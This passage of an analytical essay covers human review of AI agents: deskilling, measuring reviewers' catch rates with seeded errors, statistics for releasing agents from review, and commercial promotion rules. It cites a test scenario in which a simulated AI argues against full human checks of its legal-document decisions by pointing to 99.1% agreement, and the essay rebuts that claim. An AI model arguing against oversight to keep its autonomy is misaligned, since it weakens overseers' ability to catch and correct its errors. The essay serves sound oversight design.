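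The most direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor looks. As Zhou reports, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. In the three months before its introduction, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations, compared with 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software in the three months after.

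A drop of six percentage points is large, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the software or not, so something else may have changed between the two periods. For example, the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the drop is more striking. The researchers adjusted for this difference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified no other study with direct evidence of such a loss.

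A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

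| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software. Their unadjusted detection rate was also higher after they stopped using it than before they started, but the patients in the last phase were older and more of them had symptoms. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, that gain almost disappeared. The experienced doctors' rates didn't change significantly at any point. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect in either direction.

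The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software.

That would reassure the benefits office only a little, because its reviewer works with the agent every day, as the Polish doctors did with their software. She may also lose more practice than they did. A colonoscopist using software still performs the whole examination, but a reviewer may go months without deciding a case from the beginning. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. The office could have her decide a few claims a week without the agent, preferably the kinds she most needs to judge well.

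### When review adds accuracy

Researchers were already pessimistic about human oversight before AI agents became common. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that called for it. He concluded that people could not reliably do what the policies required, and that the policies therefore made it easier for governments to justify using faulty algorithms. The newer experiments provide some numbers on this problem, though for programmers rather than officials. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, governance frameworks still contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what is required of them at each decision.

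*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something went better. The combination improved on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

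For an office considering removing its reviewer, the relevant comparison is how the agent performs with and without her on each class of action. A person who knows the claimants may well be better than the agent at noticing a strange request and worse at checking an address against a database. Her value depends on which of these skills the class requires.

Colonoscopy shows that people and software can do well together. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it. But Zhou's own hospital found no benefit in a three-month trial and stopped using the software. In colonoscopy, the doctor also does the searching and the software points out what she might have missed, whereas in an approval queue the agent has already decided and the person has to find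 its mistake.

Review also helped in the coding experiment, though less than one would hope. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects, all of which would otherwise have gone through. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they more often checked the right thing and interpreted the results better. Practice may explain part of this improvement. Still, the benefits office could tell its reviewer which mistakes got past her with very little effort, and many reviewers probably never find out.

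What the organisation asks people to review may also matter. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting work. People can reject a plan because of taste, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors, but it suggests that the same users who routinely approve individual commands will object when asked about something larger.

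Interrupting an agent is another form of review. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Claude Code users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. The study interprets the increase as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says of the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

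About a third of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who approve everything automatically have no prompts to reject, so they have to interrupt if they want to object. The figures therefore don't show what share of the agent's mistakes experienced users catch. Anthropic published unflattering results for human review, but it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

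### Measuring the catch rate

The obvious statistic to collect is the override rate, the share of proposals that the reviewer rejects or changes. A low rate does not necessarily mean that the agent is good. The two invented offices below each handle 1,000 letters, about a month's work, and neither reviewer rejects a correct letter.

| | Good agent, moderate reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
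|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters proposed | 20 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 10% |
| Letters rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong letters sent | 10 | 90 |

Both offices have an override rate of 1%, but one sends out nine times as many wrong letters. If reviewers reject no correct proposals, the override rate equals the agent's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' catch rate, so it isn't enough to work out either one. A clean record isn't enough either.

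A falling override rate is just as ambiguous without a separate measure of how well the work is going. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy reports both for the company's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times they intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which makes the drop in interventions look like a good sign.

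Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest several warning signs that a reviewer's attention is slipping. She may take less and less time while approving the same share of proposals, spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to monitor and can justify a closer look, but they don't measure how many mistakes she misses.

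The benefits office can measure what share of errors a reviewer catches by putting known mistakes into the queue. It records which ones the reviewer rejects or corrects and divides that number by the number it planted. Each seeded error should look like an ordinary proposal and arrive at an ordinary time, and the software must stop it from taking effect if the reviewer approves it. This was simple in Anthropic's test because the vendor changed only the text on the screen. The benefits office would need to mark each seeded proposal in a way that the payment program can read but the reviewer can't see.

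Suppose the office seeds one wrong bank change a week and the reviewer catches 40 of 50 in a year. Her measured catch rate is 80%, which is what the office needs if its agent gets one change in 200 wrong. But with only 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. At those rates, between 0.5 and 1.7 of the agent's wrong changes would get past her each year. The office tolerates one, so a full year of seeding would not show whether she catches enough. Smaller tests are even less informative, since a reviewer who catches only three mistakes in four has about a 6% chance of catching ten out of ten.

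Seeding more proposals to improve the measurement would take up the reviewer's time. Four seeded proposals a day would raise arrivals from 10 to 10.5 an hour. By the simple queue formula, the average time to a decision would rise from 30 minutes to 40. Families seeking emergency grants would also wait longer unless their requests went first.

Seeding may also raise the catch rate it is meant to measure. With one seeded error a week, about one in 19 bank changes in the queue is wrong instead of one in 200, and seeing errors more often may keep the reviewer more alert. If the office then stops seeding because her results are good, her catch rate may fall. It makes more sense to keep seeding permanently at a low rate and treat the extra alertness as a benefit.

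The choice of planted errors matters at least as much as their number. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, so an office could get almost any catch rate by planting harder or easier errors. The best source is the agent's own past mistakes, including those found through complaints or later audits. The office should keep separate results for each action class and, where it has enough data, for each kind of mistake. It still can't plant mistakes that nobody has thought of, including new ones that fraudsters will try to invent.

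A second person should recheck some of the reviewer's rejections too. Otherwise she can improve her score just by rejecting more, which would hurt claimants.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that measuring reviewers with seeded errors, which they call "canaries", is also workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge performance. They suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A reviewer whose pay depended on her catch rate would have good reason to learn what the planted errors look like, and her measured rate would then rise without her catching more real ones. Reviewers should probably know that some proposals are tests, as long as they can't tell which.

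## How many clean decisions justify removing the reviewer

Suppose the benefits office keeps a perfect record, in which every wrong proposal is marked as wrong. A real record may be less reliable because it depends on what the reviewer notices, but the perfect case shows the minimum number of decisions the office would need. That number depends mostly on the tolerable failure rate, and ranges from little more than a day's worth of letters to over a century's worth of benefit stops.

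### The zero-failure rule

A bad agent can have a lucky run. An agent that gets 8% of its letters wrong still has a 43% chance of getting ten in a row right. Longer runs are harder to explain by luck, and a short formula gives the number of clean decisions needed.

Call the agent's failure rate ε and assume that each decision is an independent trial, like the toss of a coin. The chance that one decision is right is 1 − ε, and the chance that N decisions in a row are right is (1 − ε) multiplied by itself N times. The record excludes a failure rate of ε at confidence 1 − δ if

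(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. An agent with that failure rate, or a higher one, would then produce such a record at most one time in twenty. Solving for N gives the number of clean decisions required:

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

To exclude a small failure rate ε with 95% confidence, the office needs N clean decisions, where N is roughly 3/ε. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, N is about 3,000.

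Ten clean decisions are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that is right 74.1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting ten in a row right, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only failure rates above 25.9%.

Taneja and Weber point out that 25.9% is the highest failure rate that ten clean trials cannot rule out, and that much better agents produce the same record more often. It is therefore not the chance that the eleventh decision is wrong. Calculating that chance requires an assumption about how good the agent was likely to be before the trials. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the chance is 1 in 12, or 8.3%. An office with good reason to expect a reliable agent would arrive at a lower figure.

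The benefits office needs these records at 95% confidence, counting 250 working days a year:

| Action class | Tolerable failure rate | Clean decisions needed | Decisions a day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a claimant | 5% | 59 | 50 | Just over a day |
| Change of bank account | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 | About 3 years |
| Stop of a household's benefit | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 | About 120 years |

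The classes with the strictest error limits also have the fewest decisions, which is why they take so much longer than the others to build a long enough clean record. If ten clean decisions were enough for every class, an agent that gets one bank change in 200 wrong, five times the tolerable rate, would pass 95% of the time.

Accepting a lower confidence level does not help much. At 80% confidence, the office would still need 1,609 clean bank changes, which would take about a year and a half. The rule could also release from review as many as one in five agents whose failure rate was at the limit.

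Taneja and Weber use the same formula to propose thresholds for their tool. They suggest 29 clean runs for edits to documentation and tests (tolerating a 10% failure rate), 59 for ordinary commands (5%), and 149 for changes to business logic (2%). A limit of 0.5% would take 598. For the permanent exceptions, they set the tolerable rate at zero, which no finite number of clean runs can establish.

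Taneja and Weber's company makes the tool, so they have an interest in customers trusting its promotion rule. But the formula is standard statistics, and it doesn't make the product look better, since the default threshold is still ten. The tolerable failure rates are more open to question because Taneja and Weber chose them, and each office has to choose its own.

Many good agents also fail this test. An agent that gets only 1% of letters wrong, well within the office's limit, has a 55% chance of getting 59 in a row right. The office can pass more good agents by reviewing more letters and allowing a few errors. If it reviews 124 letters and accepts up to two errors, a pass still gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, and the agent with a 1% failure rate now passes 87% of the time. The office must choose its test before it starts, because switching to the longer test after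 finding an error in the first 59 letters gives a bad agent a second chance to pass.

### What an honest record still leaves open

The formula assumes that each decision is independent, but an agent's mistakes often occur in clusters. If the office's letters come in batches of ten from the same template, and a fault in the template makes the whole batch wrong, 60 clean letters count as only six independent trials. Six clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 39%. Taneja and Weber therefore treat their thresholds as minimums.

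The decisions also have to resemble those the agent will make later. The office could collect 59 letters in a little over a day, but letters from February would not include the ones it sends when benefit rates change in April. Choosing the 59 at random from several months would be safer.

Bank changes have the opposite problem, because three years is a long time to keep an agent unchanged. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon Web Services, warns that an agent can be accurate on Monday and make things up on Tuesday after a new prompt or model update. If the office replaces the model every year, no single version will make 2,995 bank changes there. Combining the records of several versions would be reasonable only if the office had other evidence that those versions behaved alike.

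Testing many classes separately gives more agents a chance to pass by luck. Taneja and Weber calculate that an organisation with 100 separate records should expect about five wrong promotions, with a 99.4% chance of at least one. They assume that all 100 failure rates are at the limit, which is close to the worst case. An organisation whose agents are mostly good would make fewer wrong promotions. To keep the chance of any wrong promotion below 5% even in that near-worst case, an organisation could divide the 5% among the records. Each record with a failure-rate limit of 5% would then need 149 clean decisions instead of 59.

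Failures can still happen after a correct promotion. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions produce five failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. The office's limit for bank changes is roughly one wrong change a year, so it has accepted a 63% chance of at least one in a year.

A 95% chance of a year without a wrong payment requires a failure rate below about 1 in 19,500. Showing that rate would take some 58,000 clean bank changes, or 58 years. A manager who hears "95% confidence" may mistake it for that 95% chance. Taneja and Weber recommend first deciding how many failures the organisation can accept over a period, then calculating the record it needs.

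People who want to cause a failure can also try more than once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. In its example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each one. The researchers want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The test results support this for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent keeps each step it has completed.

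Something similar could happen at the benefits office, where a fraudster might change a claimant's email address, then her telephone number, and then her bank account. If the office rejects the bank change but leaves the new email address in place, his next attempt needs fewer changes to succeed. The failure rate for single decisions does not show this, so the office should also undo the earlier changes when it rejects the last one.

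### Why a counter that restarts is too lenient

Some promotion rules, including Taneja and Weber's, reset the count of clean decisions to zero after each rejection and let the agent try again. These rules are less strict than they look. One mistake erases the agent's progress, but the agent can try any number of times, and each new run is another chance to pass by luck. Unless somebody ends the process, such a rule will eventually promote any agent that sometimes succeeds.

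If p is the share of decisions the agent gets right, the average number of decisions before it reaches N clean ones in a row is:

average number of decisions = (1 − p^N) / ((1 − p) × p^N)

For the office's letters, this gives:

| Letters the agent gets wrong | Average until 10 clean in a row | Average until 59 clean in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 81 |
| 5% | 13 | 392 |
| 8% | 16 | 1,699 |
| 20% | 42 | 2.6 million |

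With a threshold of ten, an agent that gets a fifth of its letters wrong would, on average, write unattended before the end of the first day. A threshold of 59 keeps that agent under review for about two centuries, but it releases an agent with an 8% failure rate after about seven weeks. The 95% confidence applied only to the first 59 letters. With unlimited attempts, the chance of wrongly releasing the agent with the 8% failure rate rises to 100%.

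Taneja and Weber give 392 as the number of decisions people have to review to reach the threshold. It is also a measure of how soon the rule releases from review an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. The delay burdens reviewers when the agent is good but protects against a bad one, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which kind of agent is under review.

Restarting the count of clean decisions makes sense if someone changed the agent after the mistake. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the repaired software for a long time without failure seems to be the only way to be confident that it hasn't. But if nobody changed the agent, the earlier decisions are still evidence about it, and discarding them hides how often it fails.

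A manager can create the same problem without a counter if she looks at the record every Friday and releases the agent the first time the numbers look good enough, because each check gives the agent another chance to pass. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* makes the general point that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own calibration.

One remedy is a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks from the start. The statistician Abraham Wald developed tests of this kind in the 1940s. For letters, the office could keep a score that begins at 1 and changes after every decision:

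- After a correct letter, multiply the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042.
- After a wrong letter, multiply it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
- Release letters from review if the score reaches 20.

The numbers come from comparing an agent that gets 5% of letters wrong with one that gets 1% wrong. Each multiplier is the chance of a result with the better agent divided by its chance with the worse one. The better agent is slightly more likely to get a letter right, while the worse one is five times as likely to get it wrong.

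For an agent with a 5% failure rate, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so its score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching £20, however long she plays. For agents with higher failure rates, the average multiplier is below 1, so the same bound holds. The office can therefore check the score after every letter for years, and an agent with a failure rate at or above the limit will still have at most a 5% chance of ever being released, as long as the letters are independent.

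This delays a good agent very little. An agent with no errors reaches 20 after 73 letters instead of 59, and each wrong letter adds about 39 correct ones to the requirement instead of restarting the count. An agent that gets 1% of letters wrong needs about 120 letters on average, or two and a half days.

An agent that gets 3% wrong meets the office's limit, but its score tends to fall, so it may never pass the test. The office could compare 5% with 3% instead of 1%, but the test would then take longer for every agent. Bank changes would be slow to release whatever multipliers the office chose. A test comparing error rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 needs 3,327 changes even if the agent makes no mistakes.

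### Promotion rules in use

Commercial products mostly use simpler rules. Adjudon's product for controlling AI decisions can automatically approve a group of similar cases, such as small refunds from a customer-support agent, according to its *Auto-Approval* documentation. The group must first have at least 50 observations with an approval rate of at least 95%, and two people must sign off. The permission expires unless it passes another check within 90 days, and it can never override a rule that blocks an action outright.

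Adjudon calls these thresholds deliberately conservative and says that 50 observations make the approval rate statistically meaningful. But a group can qualify with two rejections in 50, and at 95% confidence its true failure rate could then be as high as about 12%. Even with 50 approvals out of 50, it could be as high as 5.8%, just over the office's limit for letters. An agent with an 8% failure rate has a 23% chance of qualifying at the fiftieth letter, and it gets more chances later if the product keeps checking.

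The company also defends its 95% threshold by saying that reviewers disagree roughly ten times as often at 90% as at 95%. It gives no data for this, and if disagreement means rejection, the rate only doubles, from 5% to 10%. The other safeguards are easier to defend. Two people must agree to the promotion, so a lucky run is not enough, and the 90-day limit gives the office a regular chance to notice that the agent has changed.

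AWS's design uses a trust score from 0 to 100 instead of counting approvals. The score covers an agent's last 50 actions and combines accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each), and efficiency (15%). Agents start with permission only to read and list information. At the top level, they have full access and people check their actions only afterwards. That level starts at 91 points, but to move up to it an agent must hold a score of at least 96 for the whole 50-action window. If an agent's safety score falls below a separate minimum, it moves to a lower level immediately.

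An average like this can hide a high failure rate. Suppose the benefits office's agent gets 8% of its actions wrong, the reviewer rejects them all, and the agent scores 100 on consistency, compliance and efficiency. Its accuracy score would be 92, and the rejections would also limit its safety score to 92, because AWS lowers the maximum by one point for each percentage point of rejections. The total would be 96.4, enough for full access unless the office had set its safety minimum above 92.

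The agent also gets a single score for all types of action. At the benefits office, a window of 50 actions would contain about 31 letters, two or three bank changes and sometimes no benefit stops. The decision to grant full access would therefore depend mainly on letters. An organisation can change the weights and limits, which are only a template, but 50 actions are too few to measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 whatever the weights.

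AWS has other safeguards that don't depend on the score. The software mixes in test cases with known answers, and a single unauthorised action in an adversarial test keeps a new version out of production. Separate guidance, AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, classifies any increase in an agent's autonomy as a high-risk change. Somebody can propose promoting an agent with a good record, but a technical lead and a business owner must both approve it.

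A third kind of rule learns the boundary from the reviewer's answers. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) describes software that estimates the chance that a person would approve each action. It allows the action if the chance is high, blocks it if the chance is low, and asks the person if it is in between. An approval also counts partly towards similar actions, so approval to write a file in one folder counts partly towards writing one in a neighbouring folder.

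Ou tested this on a simulated supervisor whose tolerance for risk changed during the run. In the validation phase, which included an abrupt change in that tolerance, the software decided 68% of actions without asking, and 97.3% of those decisions were correct. In the test phase, it decided 64% without asking and got 99.7% of those right. A version that learned about each tool separately made nearly all its decisions without asking but got only about 70% right in each phase. Sharing evidence between tools helped in the simulation, and it cut the number of questions to the supervisor by almost half compared with asking every time.

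The false-allow rate, or how often the software let through actions the supervisor would have refused, was 2.4% in the validation phase and 0.3% in the test phase. Either rate would be acceptable for letters, but even 0.3% is three times the office's limit for bank changes. The software learns what the supervisor would approve, which may differ from what is correct.

Ou also reports that the software stops asking about a kind of action once it is confident, so it can miss a later change in the supervisor's tolerance. Choosing questions at random did slightly better than asking only about uncertain cases. A benefits office using such a system could send some actions to the reviewer at random, including ones the software was sure about.

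### Why very low failure rates are hard to show

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft and nuclear plants long before AI agents. One requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence a failure-free period could justify in software that had to meet such a requirement. They concluded that, if an observer has no other information, software that has run for a certain time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

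The same holds roughly for counts of decisions. If the office's agent handled three years of bank changes without a mistake, and nobody knew anything else about it, there would be about an even chance that the next three years would also be clean.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take for a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy would take an average of 1,141,550 years to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They concluded that testing alone could not establish such reliability.

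Repairing each fault as it appears improves reliability, but more and more slowly. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time between failures increased less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that rarely cause failures can stay hidden for a very long time. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

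An office may have other evidence about the agent, such as the supplier's test results or its success elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini agree that such evidence should count, and their method includes it. But when the required reliability is far beyond anything the test could show, nearly all the confidence has to come from what the observer believed before the test. In one of their examples, an observer wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before starting. Littlewood and Strigini object to strong beliefs only when they lack scientific support, and they thought that claims for software methods usually lacked it.

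The benefits office's limits are far less extreme than an aircraft's, and it may also qualify for an exception that Butler and Finelli describe. If a system receives inputs rarely but processes them quickly, a short test can cover many years' worth of inputs. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time they calculate falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. Flight controls can't use this exception because they receive many inputs a second.

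Benefit stops are much closer to the exception. The office makes one a day, but at ten seconds each, an agent could work through 29,956 old cases in about 83 hours. Somebody would still have to establish the right answer in each case, which Butler and Finelli warn often takes longer than running the test. At five minutes a case, this would take one reviewer about 312 full working days, far less than 120 years. The 2,995 bank changes would take only 31 days.

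The office would need that many suitable old cases, with enough of the original evidence to judge them. The cases would also have to resemble future ones, and old bank changes cannot include a type of fraud that nobody has tried yet. So a test on old cases can reveal a bad agent quickly, but it supports promoting the agent only to the extent that future cases resemble the old ones.

### When volume makes a record informative

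Driverless cars show that a record can be strong evidence even about rare and irreversible harm. According to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 82% fewer involving any injury.

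Waymo has had serious crashes, but it has driven enough miles to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Its safety dashboard reports 47 fewer serious crashes, or 94% fewer, over about 220 million miles through March 2026. This implies about 50 for human drivers and three for Waymo. Three is a small number, so luck could have played a part. But even at the upper 95% confidence limit, Waymo's rate would mean about eight crashes over that distance, still more than 80% below the human figure.

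Human drivers have about 50 serious crashes in 220 million miles, or one every 4.4 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless car would need about 13 million miles without one to show that it does better. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so its fleet covers that distance in little more than three weeks. The benefits office needs three years to collect equivalent evidence about bank changes, although a limit of one wrong change in 1,000 sounds much less demanding than one serious crash in 4.4 million miles.

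The comparison relies on the company's own figures, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data. It also notes that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, so the record provides little evidence about country roads. The rarest crashes remain the hardest to judge, since a type ten times rarer than crashes with serious injuries would require about 130 million clean miles.

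A supplier of benefits software might try to reach similar volumes by combining records from several offices. If 100 offices like this one used the same agent, they would make 2,995 bank changes in about eight working days and 29,956 benefit stops in a little over a year. This is probably the most realistic way to obtain a long enough record for rare decisions. The offices would have to run the same version with the same settings, have similar claimants and record mistakes in the same way. Taneja and Weber recognise that pooling would make evidence easier to gather, but for now they prefer to keep records separate, so that an agent isn't trusted in one place because it behaved well in another.

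Pooling also makes shared faults more important. One misleading form or new type of fraud could affect all 100 offices in the same week, so their decisions are not fully independent. If the offices all released bank changes based on the same record, they would all be exposed to the same mistake.

Waymo's cars also drove those miles without a person at the wheel, so their record shows how the system performs unsupervised. Adding more offices would not provide this evidence, because every bank change in the office's record went through a reviewer first.

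## What a record made under review leaves out

The benefits office wants to know how its agent will perform without a reviewer, but all its evidence comes from decisions that were reviewed. This is a selection problem, because the review also determined what could appear in the record. The reviewer stops some mistakes before they reach a claimant, so the office's results look better than the agent's own work. She also misses some, which makes the agent look more accurate than it is.

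### Good reviewers and poor reviewers

If the agent gets 5% of its letters wrong and the reviewer stops 80% of those, 1% of letters go out with a mistake. That rises to 5% once the office stops reviewing letters. At 50 letters a day, the office would go from sending one wrong letter every two days to sending five every two days, even though the agent hasn't changed. The office couldn't have predicted this rise from complaints made during review, since claimants can't complain about letters that never reached them.

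Removing the reviewer multiplies the number of wrong actions by 1 / (1 − catch rate). The number rises fivefold if the catch rate is 80% and twentyfold if it is 95%, so the office loses more by removing a better reviewer.

Most promotion rules count rejections as well as complaints, which helps only if the reviewer notices the mistakes. If an agent makes errors in 5% of its letters and the reviewer notices 20% of them, errors appear in the record for only 1% of letters. Using the zero-failure formula, the office requires 59 clean letters in a row. The agent should achieve that only about 5% of the time, but with this reviewer it has a 55% chance of producing 59 letters that look clean.

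| Catch rate | Errors on record | Wrong letters sent under review | Wrong letters sent after promotion | Chance of 59 "clean" letters in a row | "Clean" letters needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 80% | 4% | 1% | 5% | 9% | 74 |
| 20% | 1% | 4% | 5% | 55% | 299 |
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 100% | No number is enough |

The last column uses the zero-failure formula with the tolerable failure rate multiplied by the catch rate. At a catch rate of 20%, the requirement for bank changes rises from 2,995 clean decisions to about 15,000, or from three years to fifteen.

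The office tolerates one wrong bank change a year, so it needs a better check than a reviewer who catches only a fifth of the errors. If the agent gets one change in 200 wrong, about four wrong changes a year get past this reviewer, and five would go through without her. Removing her therefore does little harm, even if the record is wrong. But if the office trusted a record that made the agent look more accurate than it is, it would drop the check instead of improving it.

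Some errors never enter the queue. If a claimant writes that her children have nothing to eat and the agent proposes only a polite letter, the reviewer may approve the letter without learning that the agent should have proposed an emergency grant. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes a similar gap. Two reviewers accepted 85% and 82% of an agent's findings about scholars' work without changes, and added none of their own. The study notes that the agent had deliberately listed too many findings so that the reviewers could prune them, and that judging this list could not reveal what it lacked. A separate comparison revealed omissions. In one group of five scholars, people found 85% of the known online profiles and the agent found 76%, mostly because it couldn't search Google Scholar.

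### What 99.1% agreement means

A manager may cite how often people agree with the agent instead of counting its errors. An AI system makes this argument in a simulated exchange that *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) uses to test how strongly models resist giving up autonomy. The system's instructions describe a fictional law firm where it decides which documents to hand over in a lawsuit. Some are privileged, meaning the other side has no right to see them. Junior lawyers spot-check about 2% of its decisions each week and agree with about 99.1% of those they check. One past case involved 412,000 documents.

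Another model, playing a junior partner, suggests that a person check every privilege decision. The system answers that "99.1% agreement means human review is not meaningfully altering outcomes." The firm and its figures are invented, but a real manager could easily make the same argument.

If the agreement rate held across the whole case, people would disagree with the system on 0.9% of the 412,000 documents, or roughly 3,700. A 2% spot-check would cover 8,240 documents and find about 74 of those disagreements. Review therefore changes few outcomes at this firm largely because people look at so few documents, so the small number of changes is not evidence that a full review would change equally few.

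Not all 3,700 would be the system's mistakes. The system also argues that human reviewers disagree about privilege, so a second look may only replace one uncertain judgement with another. This is fair, but if the lawyers' judgement is unreliable, their 99.1% agreement with the system is weak evidence that it is right. The system's objection that full review would add weeks or months to a case is stronger, although it concerns delay and not accuracy.

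High agreement is especially weak evidence when the important cases are rare. Suppose 1% of the 412,000 documents are privileged, or 4,120. The system could miss 90% of them and still agree with a perfect reviewer 99.1% of the time if it got the other documents right, and nearly all of those are easy. If one in 200 requests to change bank details is fraudulent, an agent that accepts every request is right 99.5% of the time but catches no fraud.

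Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the example with the missed documents, chance agreement is about 98.9%, so kappa is only 0.18. Raw agreement can also be much higher than kappa in real data. In *Arya Forge* (2026), an audit of financial data for AI systems, two AI reviewers checked 200 records. They agreed on 80% of the records about whether the numbers were correct, with a kappa of 0.57.

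Kappa still can't detect mistakes that both reviewers make. The two reviewers in *Arya Forge* ran on the same model, and the audit warns that their agreement does not establish accuracy. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), a person and an AI agent labelled 200 statements without seeing the earlier labels and agreed on the attribution of 199, but the study cautions that they could share errors. A reviewer in an approval queue sees the agent's answer before forming her own, so her agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than theirs.

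### Which evidence survives a change

Even an accurate record covers only one version of the agent, with the tools it had and the requests people made at the time. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out how much an organisation can still learn from old logs after changing its system. They follow each logged run to the first step where the changed system would act differently. If there is no such step, the old result still counts. If the changed system would have stopped the run, the organisation can usually determine the new result, provided it has decided how to count a stop and knows what harm had already happened. If the run would have continued differently, the log can't show what would have happened next.

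A stricter check is easier to judge from old logs than a looser one. When an agent has acted freely, its log shows which actions a stricter check would have stopped, but once a strict check has stopped an action, nobody knows what that action would have done. Zhao and colleagues therefore require further evidence before an organisation uses a stricter check's log to judge a looser check, such as one with no human reviewer.

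The record does put limits on what the error rate would be without review. Suppose the office has checked what happened to every letter and found that 1% went out wrong, while the reviewer rejected another 4%. If nothing else changed, between 1% and 5% of letters would go out wrong without her, depending on how many of her rejections were justified.

That condition is demanding because it covers the model, the tools and the people who use the system. When Zhao and colleagues reran 99 logged episodes, the original model reproduced every one from the same inputs and random settings, but a new model reproduced none. The new model was not necessarily worse, but nobody could determine from the old log how it would behave. A benefits office may not know that it has a new model, because a supplier can replace the model without changing the product's name.

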